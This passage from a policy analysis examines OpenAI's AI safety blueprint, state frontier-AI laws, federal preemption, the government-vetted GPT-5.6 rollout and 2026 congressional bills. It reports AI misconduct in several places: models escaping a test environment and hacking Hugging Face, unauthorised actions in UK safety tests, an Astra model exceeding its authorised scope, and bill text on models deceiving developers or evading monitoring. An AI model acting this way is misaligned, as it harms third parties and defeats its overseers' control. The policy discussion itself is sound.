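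Khan warns that unless Congress defines "the same frontier safety risks" precisely, courts will have to define it through years of litigation. The boundary between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection is especially unclear. If a state required banks to check AI tools for security flaws before using them, a developer might argue that the state was regulating cyber risk, and the state could reply that it was regulating banks. Khan also notes that OpenAI doesn't say what rules would govern privacy, discrimination and fraud.

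OpenAI's clause is also broad because it would preempt state laws that address the same risk as federal law, even if they impose different duties. For example, Congress might require CAISI to test whether models can help with biological weapons but, as OpenAI wants, give nobody the power to block a release. If a state then passed a law letting a judge halt the release of a model that fails such a test, federal law would preempt it because both laws address the same risk. The blueprint would thus prevent states, as well as CAISI, from blocking a release.

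Mowshowitz would accept a narrower clause that blocked state provisions similar to the federal ones on audits, safety frameworks and transparency. He thinks that if preemption covered all frontier risk and Congress never acted again, that would be a lot to give up for modest transparency. States might still pass harmful AI laws but not the ones that mattered. A clause based on duties would avoid this outcome, but it would also let states add requirements that developers would have to track.

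### Whether the trade is worth taking

The scope of preemption is one of Mowshowitz's five concerns about the deal. He still thinks that with good details it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" for people worried about catastrophe.

He also writes that million-dollar fines aren't enough at this level, that billion-dollar fines probably aren't either, and that the government must be able to force compliance. The penalties in the state laws are weak by this standard. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer, and a $3 million fine is at most 0.6%. OpenAI asks for "enforceable consequences" but gives no figure, and a bill that copied the state penalties would have the same problem.

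He also worries that a federal law might be well written but go unenforced or be enforced selectively. Preemption would increase that risk. Three state attorneys general can now bring cases, or soon will be able to, and a president can't tell them to stop. After preemption, enforcement would depend on the administration, and the White House has denied that it is conducting oversight of AI models. Congress could reduce the risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as some federal consumer protection laws do. Companies would still have a single set of rules, but the White House alone wouldn't control enforcement.

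The remaining two concerns are political. Mowshowitz thinks compromise has already weakened the state laws and expects Congress to weaken them further, so he wants any deal to go beyond SB 315. That fear is reasonable, given that New York's audit requirement was dropped. He also thinks politicians might act as if a modest law had solved the problem. Careful drafting can't prevent that, but a fixed date for Congress to review the law would help.

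Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has campaigned for state AI safety bills, likes much of the rest of the blueprint but is very wary of preemption, according to Mowshowitz. He worries that states would give up the process OpenAI praises. Recent history supports him. If Congress had adopted California's law and preempted other states' AI laws in January 2026, Illinois could not have added its audit requirement six months later, and OpenAI would have had no state model for the annual audits it now recommends.

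One compromise would be for preemption to expire after, say, five years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would get a period of certainty. Congress would also have to revisit the subject, which both Mowshowitz and Calvin have reason to want.

### How much certainty preemption would add

OpenAI argues that frontier risks are national and that a single regime combines strong safeguards with "regulatory certainty". In a July 15 post, Lehane warned that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers, be hard for regulators to enforce and divert money from safety work, especially at start-ups.

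Lawyers disagree about whether state AI laws form a patchwork. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see SB 315 as adding to one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework already. The second view fits the texts better. On the main duties, no state forbids what another requires, so a developer can satisfy all three laws, though with more paperwork, by following the strictest rule on each duty: reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and protecting whistleblowers.

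The start-up argument is weak for these particular laws. A company with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, and one that hasn't trained a model above the computing threshold isn't covered at all.

Lehane's concern is stronger for the future, because the state laws could diverge. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. New York's new office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office will also charge large developers for its running costs. Other states could pass laws that don't match the first three.

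The state laws already offer a partial solution that doesn't need preemption. Each lets state officials designate a federal standard that developers can follow instead of the state's own rules:

- **California** allows this for incident reporting, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that breaks the federal standard also breaks California law.
- **New York** has a similar arrangement for incident reporting, but developers must send the state copies of their federal reports.
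- **Illinois** would accept a federal standard for its whole law, provided that the standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

Congress could therefore pass a reporting duty modelled on the state laws and let California and New York recognise it. In the earlier example, one federal report would satisfy both states, as long as the developer sent New York a copy. The developer would have to report separately to Illinois until the federal standard met that state's conditions, including independent audits. All three states could still bring a case if the developer reported nothing and the federal government did not act.

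This wouldn't give OpenAI everything it wants. All three states would keep their own rules on safety frameworks. Officials in California and New York may recognise a federal standard but don't have to, and other states could do as they liked. It would still remove some duplication without leaving a gap in regulation, because the state rule would apply until an equivalent federal one was ready. SB 53 also includes a clause saying it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could start with recognition and still choose preemption later.

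### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI asked for preemption more than a year before the blueprint, but on different terms. On March 13, 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House the company's suggestions for its AI Action Plan. He counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and warned that this patchwork could weaken America's lead. He proposed protecting companies from liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they cooperated with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary" basis. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. In a footnote, he acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

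The blueprint still asks for federal preemption of state AI laws but offers much more in exchange. Developers would have legal duties, and the most capable models would eventually face mandatory evaluation. The blueprint also treats the state laws as a model for Congress. OpenAI reversed its emphasis on liability as well, after asking for protection in 2025 and then opposing "blanket safe harbors" in 2026.

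In the meantime, California and New York had passed laws milder than SB 1047, and Congress had not overridden them. OpenAI may have become convinced that such rules were useful, or it may have accepted laws it couldn't stop and tried to prevent stricter ones, and the documents fit either explanation.

In the July 15 post, Lehane went a little further, arguing that until Congress acts, states can create a national standard themselves "by passing laws that mirror one another". He didn't mention preemption, though he still wanted a "single national frontier safety regime". He reduced the essential parts of a state law to three: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He thought states should leave managing major national security risks and carrying out highly technical reviews to federal experts, who could do both better.

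States would have less freedom than OpenAI's phrase for them, "laboratories of democracy", suggests. They could copy the existing laws, but Lehane would discourage them from trying new rules on frontier safety. He wrote that the country would otherwise risk "policy creep". Yet he praised Illinois's audit rule, which was an addition to the laws in California and New York.

OpenAI's conduct on state AI laws has been mixed. NYU Stern's center reports that the company, like Anthropic, stayed out of the industry's campaign against SB 315. According to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, OpenAI also expressed support for the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future, a political spending network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later announced plans to oppose the act's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores. Mowshowitz welcomed the blueprint and said he would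 be satisfied if it became the position of both OpenAI and the political groups it supports.

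## How the voluntary order worked on OpenAI's next model

About three weeks after Altman praised the June order, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, releasing it to about 20 government-approved organisations on June 26 and to the public on July 9. The order's voluntary process didn't exist yet, so officials and the company improvised one.

### Who asked, and on what authority

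The request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Altman told staff about it on Wednesday, June 24. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

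The June order gives the heads of both offices only an advisory role in designing the reviews, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out.

OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, cites no law that required the company to agree, and there may not be one. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He sees no obvious basis in existing national security statutes for making a company submit a model.

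Officials did have another kind of leverage. On June 12, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had already worked with the government on testing Fable and received explicit approval to deploy it. The government phoned at 1 p.m. to demand a rollback, without explaining the threat, and sent the export control letter about four and a half hours later. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, but when Altman briefed his staff 12 days later, the company had just seen what could happen to a rival, even one with the government's approval.

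### What OpenAI and the government tested

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI tested Sol's hacking ability on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome browser. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on severe risks.

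The company also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to run automated attacks on its own safeguards, searching for universal jailbreaks. These are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards in many situations. Outside experts tried to break the safeguards too, and continued during the preview.

The public knows much less about the government's part. OpenAI says it showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. Neither account establishes which agency ran tests on GPT-5.6, how long they took or what they found. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, which suggests that officials raised specific concerns, but he didn't say what they were.

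The limits covered all three versions of the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). General capability doesn't easily explain the limits on Terra, which OpenAI described as roughly level with its previous model, GPT-5.5. Officials may have been concerned about hacking, since Terra and Luna also did better on one hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason. A published threshold would have shown whether either version needed restricting.

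### Thirteen days of limited release

The limits soon drew criticism from Trump's allies. On June 29, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported David Sacks' warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the president's AI strategy. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the preview worldwide and would launch the model publicly on July 9.

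The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared the model. It described a "monthlong standoff" with restrictions from mid-June, but the preview began on June 26, so the limited release lasted 13 days. Commerce includes both CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls, so it could have cleared the model because of test results, a decision not to use those controls, or both.

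The order's 30-day limit applies to the time before trusted partners receive a model, so it did not cover the 13 days, during which OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6. The order sets no limit on how long that stage can last.

| | What happened with GPT-5.6 | June order | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led for the government? | Two White House offices made the request, and Commerce reportedly gave clearance | Treasury, NSA and CISA | CAISI |
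| Which models? | All three versions | Those above the classified cyber threshold | The most capable |
| Who chose the first customers? | OpenAI proposed names and the government approved them | The developer and officials together | The developer |
| How long could the government delay a release? | 13 days of limited release | It has no power to delay one | Until CAISI finished or missed its deadline |
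| What did the public learn about the results? | That OpenAI had made "many changes" | Nothing required | CAISI's findings and the developer's response |

If the blueprint had been law and CAISI had been ready, OpenAI would have had to submit at least Sol for testing. It could then have sold the model to anyone, whatever CAISI found. But it would have had to publish the findings and explain its response, so customers would know what the "many changes" were.

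The blueprint would probably not have applied in June 2026, because CAISI didn't have the staff or money for required testing. The blueprint also wouldn't stop a White House office from making an informal request. Congress could require officials to put any request to restrict a release in writing, cite their legal authority and publish the request within a few weeks. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, and the developer would have a written request to dispute.

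### Whether OpenAI needed permission

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported that OpenAI had agreed in early June to take part in the voluntary reviews. By the end of the month, many people thought the reviews were no longer voluntary. Engadget summed up the request as "So much for voluntary review" (Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who saw "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. They also cite Dean Ball's argument that the country had had "informal" licensing since Mythos.

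OpenAI, by contrast, described its decision as voluntary and said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. That is close to the order's provision for developers and agencies to choose trusted partners together. But Altman told his staff that the government was "approving" customers. The best way to tell feedback from approval would be to find out whether officials ever rejected a name and whether OpenAI could have gone ahead anyway, but neither is public.

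OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It said in its announcement that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos without a reported government request. OpenAI might have chosen some kind of preview anyway, though probably not one where officials vetted the customers. The company said it didn't want this arrangement to become the "long-term default" but called it the strongest path to broader availability.

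That last phrase is the best evidence for the warning that voluntary review can become a requirement to get permission in practice. A company that believed it could release the model whenever it liked wouldn't need a path to doing so. The case supports the warning fairly strongly, although OpenAI never tested what would happen if it refused.

GPT-5.6 provides little evidence of how the order would work in other cases. It was one model from one cooperative company, and the limits ended about three weeks before the agencies had to finish their framework. A published process might have been quicker or more predictable, and a smaller developer with fewer contacts in Washington might have waited longer.

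There is also little evidence on whether the delay made anyone safer. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests of two models. Sol was responsible for two and Anthropic's Mythos 5 for the other 17, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so its results are weak evidence about the product OpenAI's customers were using.

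### What the agencies had ready by August

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but most of what the public knows about its contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

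This seems narrower than the June order's hacking threshold, which a small specialised model could pass without being state-of-the-art overall. Open-weight models may not stay excluded, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding them.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then see the safeguards that customers will get, which the blueprint also wants CAISI to assess, but they would also find any serious flaw when it is most expensive to fix. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If she is right, the framework restricts internal use of a new model, which the order doesn't mention.

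The developers won at least one concession. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft and asked to continue running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

CAISI still had no announced role. Axios reported that various administration officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews. In mid-August, the White House was still deciding what NIST (CAISI's parent agency) and CISA would do, while the Office of Science and Technology Policy worked on testing standards. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments until the order was in place, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing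 unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). His office, which was also one of the two behind the GPT-5.6 request, has had far more influence in practice than the order's text suggests.

It is also unclear which developers have joined. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), and other reports add Google. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology notes that the White House announced no agreements. Meta's presence was a change, because the White House was still pressing it to submit its models in late June (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

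### What is still secret

Only part of the secrecy comes from classification. The material falls into three groups:

- **Classified:** the benchmark for hacking ability and the threshold for a covered model.
- **Withheld, though the order doesn't classify it:** the voluntary framework itself. A White House official told Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".
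- **Never officially published:** the list of participating companies, the trusted partners and the results of the government's review of GPT-5.6.

Five Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 for a public framework. They also asked which agencies decide that a model is a security risk, and how a developer can appeal.

On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The defendants listed in its *Complaint* (2026) include both White House offices that approached OpenAI and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls.

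The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it reached with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

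The secrecy probably hurts small developers the most. OpenAI and its largest rivals helped edit the rules, while a company outside the meetings can't tell whether its next model counts as covered. Nolan also reports that some smaller and open-source labs worry the framework will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models.

### The Astra model that OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in its Astra line. The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI has since released another Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI tested in November.

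OpenAI's blueprint relies on developers to act on bad test results. In June, OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 safe enough to release with its safeguards, but the government slowed the release. In September, OpenAI itself decided to hold back a model, for a fault that the June order's benchmark isn't designed to find. A model can be good at hacking and still stay within its instructions. Altman had said earlier that month that the administration had reviewed a forthcoming Astra model. If it was the same model, the public doesn't know whether officials noticed the problem.

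The decision probably hurt OpenAI, since it delayed a product in a close race with Anthropic and Google. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful. In July, two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, The Daily Signal reported. Releasing another model with the same tendency would have been hard to defend, particularly in the week OpenAI joined the White House safety accord. A developer under less scrutiny, or one further behind its rivals, might have released it.

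Outsiders also can't check the decision, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result. Cancelling a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so a release decision could not have prevented the attack. The blueprint would have outside assessors examine models in internal use, but it requires incident reports only for deployed models, so OpenAI might not have had to report the breach under its own proposal.

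## What reached Congress, and how OpenAI's position moved

Congress hasn't enacted any of OpenAI's blueprint, but lawmakers have written several of the same ideas into bills, including a permanent CAISI, outside audits, incident reports and monitoring of self-improving AI. The three main proposals in early December 2026 go against OpenAI on two points. They would let the government block a dangerous model, and they would not override stronger state laws.

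### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft on June 4, with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the 269-page text as long expected. OpenAI's blueprint is dated only two days earlier, so the overlap between them probably reflects agreement more than OpenAI's influence.

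The draft would have put CAISI into law and authorised about $100 million a year for it. Khan inferred that figure from the draft, and a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte confirms it for each year from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times CAISI's current $10 million and more than the $84 million IFP thinks it needs, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to large developers and the firms that audit them, and pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

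The draft gave OpenAI most of what it had asked for on CAISI itself, which was a statute, funding and faster hiring, but not what it wanted on testing. The federal testing programme would have been voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft created no pre-market review, licence or agency veto over releases. Private verifiers licensed by CAISI would have audited developers, who would also have had to report safety incidents. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) put the penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as California's maximum. The draft was therefore closer to the June order on government testing but to the state laws on almost everything else.

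The draft's most disputed provision would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Readers disagreed about whether this covered the frontier safety laws. The Washington Examiner reported that California's and Illinois's laws would survive, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace those two and New York's. The law firm's reading seems the more cautious one for a state to plan around, because all three laws apply only to companies that train very large models.

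OpenAI's preemption clause would be permanent but limited to frontier risks, while the draft's was temporary but potentially much wider. The draft's clause drew heavy criticism. Charlie Bullock considered the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged that its "sweeping preemption" meant it would do more harm than good as written (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner.

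### The bill that followed in July

On July 15, Lehane called the sponsors' work "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support. Eight days later, the same six members introduced a bill that included a power OpenAI had argued against.

The bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. It kept the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight and dropped most of the rest, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The bill would give the government a new power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill.

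The sponsors also narrowed preemption to state rules on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models. OpenAI's clause was broader and would override any state law on the same risks, whatever it required. Under the sponsors' version, states would have lost the power to require their own audits, but a law that let a judge halt a dangerous release might have survived. The change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft's preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

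The June draft would have had CAISI license the private verifiers, but the July version would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and write the rules, with 180 days to complete three sets of them, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI wanted CAISI's director to have a direct line to the Commerce Secretary, but the bill would give the authority to a different official.

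The bill also improved on the blueprint's incident reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control, unauthorised access to model weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition includes models that haven't been deployed, so a developer whose internal model hid its actions from monitoring would probably have to report the incident. OpenAI's wording would leave that case out.

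H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, with a second referral to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Three proposals in December

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. In the first week of December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals.

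The table relies on the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | CAISI before release, certified assessors between releases | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
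| Is testing required? | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | An evaluation regime, without binding federal safety standards | Yes, because release needs approval | Yes, before internal use as well as release |
| Can the government block a model? | No | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by decision of the Commerce Secretary |
| Liability | No blanket safe harbours, but no defined standard | No new rule reported | No new rule reported | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
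| State law | Overrides state laws on the same frontier risks | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Leaves stronger state laws alone |

All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which is OpenAI's preferred department. They differ more on who does the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private organisations, while OpenAI wants the government to lead. The SAFE draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, is the closest to OpenAI on this point and follows Khan's advice to use government staff.

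The difference between the plans is clearest when a test goes badly. Suppose evaluators find that a new model slips past its developer's monitoring during long tasks:

- Under the blueprint, the developer would publish the finding and its response, and could then release the model.
- Under MONITOR, the developer would have to wait for approval.
- Under SAFE, evaluators would have tested the model before the company deployed it internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if the danger seemed unacceptable.
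- Under FRONTIER, the model would have no binding federal safety standard to fail, but the government could still block it as dangerous.

FRONTIER lets the regulator act on risks that nobody can yet measure well, but it gives developers less warning of what the government will consider too dangerous. The June order's secret threshold creates a more serious version of the same problem. MONITOR would require approval for every covered model, so a shortage of qualified verifiers could hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. OpenAI's automatic release rule avoids that delay by allowing models to be released untested.

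SAFE would also fill a gap in the blueprint, which doesn't explain when a developer should pay for harm. Under SAFE, if a model broke into another company's systems against its developer's wishes, the developer would be liable to that company. Several labs disclosed incidents of this kind in 2026.

The three proposals would set a floor for state law, at least where state rules are stricter. If Congress required reports within 72 hours and no audits, Illinois could keep its annual audit. OpenAI's plan would remove that audit once the federal framework was in place. Hashim and colleagues call the lack of such preemption in the three proposals "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift is large, since the July version of FRONTIER still had a preemption clause.

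Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says she is still talking to him. Preemption has been a White House priority since the December order, so dropping it may have made the bill harder for a Republican to support. Hashim and colleagues don't give Obernolte's reason.

### Self-improvement in the bills

OpenAI called recursive self-improvement its most urgent concern, and lawmakers have taken up the issue. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, which is very close to what OpenAI requested. However, Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, not to the blueprint. In *Pacing the Frontier*, over 1,300 AI company staff asked the government in July to help make it possible to slow automated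 AI development.

The SAFE draft goes much further than monitoring. It would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Under the blueprint, CAISI would only measure RSI and advise policymakers.

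SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, routine testing would begin around September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt models without the regular evaluations that should inform those decisions.

### What OpenAI asked for in September

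On September 9, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). News reports made this sound like a bigger change than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's requests, and a reader could easily mistake this for a government power to stop a release.

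OpenAI's text doesn't support that reading. The word "gate" appears once, in a description of the company's procedures for its Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment". OpenAI set that requirement itself and decides whether a model meets it. Lehane asked Congress for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, national preparedness and shared measures of RSI, all of which are in the blueprint. He didn't ask it to require a gate or to create a federal power to block a model.

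Lehane did write that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". This is the closest the post comes to accepting a veto, but he didn't propose a way to enforce those bars. He also pointed to the blueprint as the path to a federal framework, so its rule that CAISI should not "approve or block deployments" still appears to be OpenAI's position.

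Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is unfair if the change is measured from June, because the blueprint had already asked Congress for compulsory evaluations, annual audits and enforceable penalties. "U-turn" would be a fairer description of the 15 months before the blueprint, since Lehane had proposed "purely voluntary" cooperation with the Commerce Department in March 2025.

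But OpenAI's position did change in September, in ways the headline missed:

- **Incidents in testing.** The blueprint's reporting duty covered only deployed models. Lehane now wanted companies to give prompt written notice when a model in development or evaluation broke through another organisation's security and got into its protected systems.
- **Monitoring.** He wanted developers to be required to watch for misaligned behaviour and to demonstrate that their safeguards work.
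- **State laws.** In July he had warned states about "policy creep". In September he wrote that they should "raise the bar" until Congress acts, and that harmonising their laws didn't mean freezing them.
- **Slowing down.** OpenAI now wanted shared standards for when labs should slow or stop development, even if that held back capabilities.

The notice requirement would have applied when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July. It is still narrower than the definition in the July FRONTIER bill, because the notice would go to the victim, and a model that deceived its developer without entering anyone else's systems wouldn't trigger it. Lehane said OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones.

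In line with its new position on state law, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in model capabilities. He didn't mention preemption in the post, though he still wanted Congress to codify the states' common baseline eventually. The omission may have been tactical, since preemption had caused most of the trouble for the June draft.

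Lehane also wrote that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should not become a way of regulating open-weight models. Within those limits, he wrote, OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially raise the safety bar" even if it would have designed them differently. The three December proposals are a good test of this because each conflicts with the blueprint on both blocking and state law.

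### The limits proposed in November

On November 30, Altman and Brockman expanded on the idea of slowing down. Hashim and colleagues report that they called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their plan, under which labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

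This goes beyond anything in the blueprint, because a lab without adequate safeguards would have to stop at the limit. But labs would set the limits by agreement, whereas under the SAFE draft CAISI would set growth bounds with the force of law. An agreement could start sooner, but it would be weaker against a lab that refused to join and might need antitrust protection.

Perplexity, the proposed measure, is also a problem because a model can become much better at hacking by practicing hacking tasks without predicting ordinary text any better. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss that improvement. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and leaves little room for opinion, but a bill that used it would also need direct tests of dangerous abilities.

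### The White House and the new Congress

The White House has generally opposed new legal duties for AI companies. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements when the June draft appeared. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described Trump as opposed to regulation. MONITOR and the SAFE draft were only days old on December 4, so these earlier positions are a better guide to how Trump might respond than anything said about the two bills.

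The administration has become more demanding outside Congress, however. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI had asked Congress in June for annual audits, but developers may get something like an audit requirement from the White House first. It would rest on a voluntary accord rather than a statute, with an intelligence official in charge rather than the Commerce Department.

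Hashim and colleagues also argue that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June supports their argument. But the White House can now ask a company to hold back a model without publishing any criteria, and a statute would bind officials as well as developers. The White House may therefore have a reason to resist even a law that resembles its own practice.

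Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the remaining weeks to push through a bill of their choosing. One candidate was a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which Hashim and Irwin thought was far from a deal. Democrats who want a stronger law now have good reason to wait, whatever OpenAI says about acting before Congress adjourns.

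The change of control should help Trahan in particular. She sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the lead on FRONTIER and will get a Democratic chair. Stopping a dangerous model also has some Republican support there. The outgoing chair, Brett Guthrie, said in October that he favoured a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", though he may have meant something much narrower than the powers in the three proposals.

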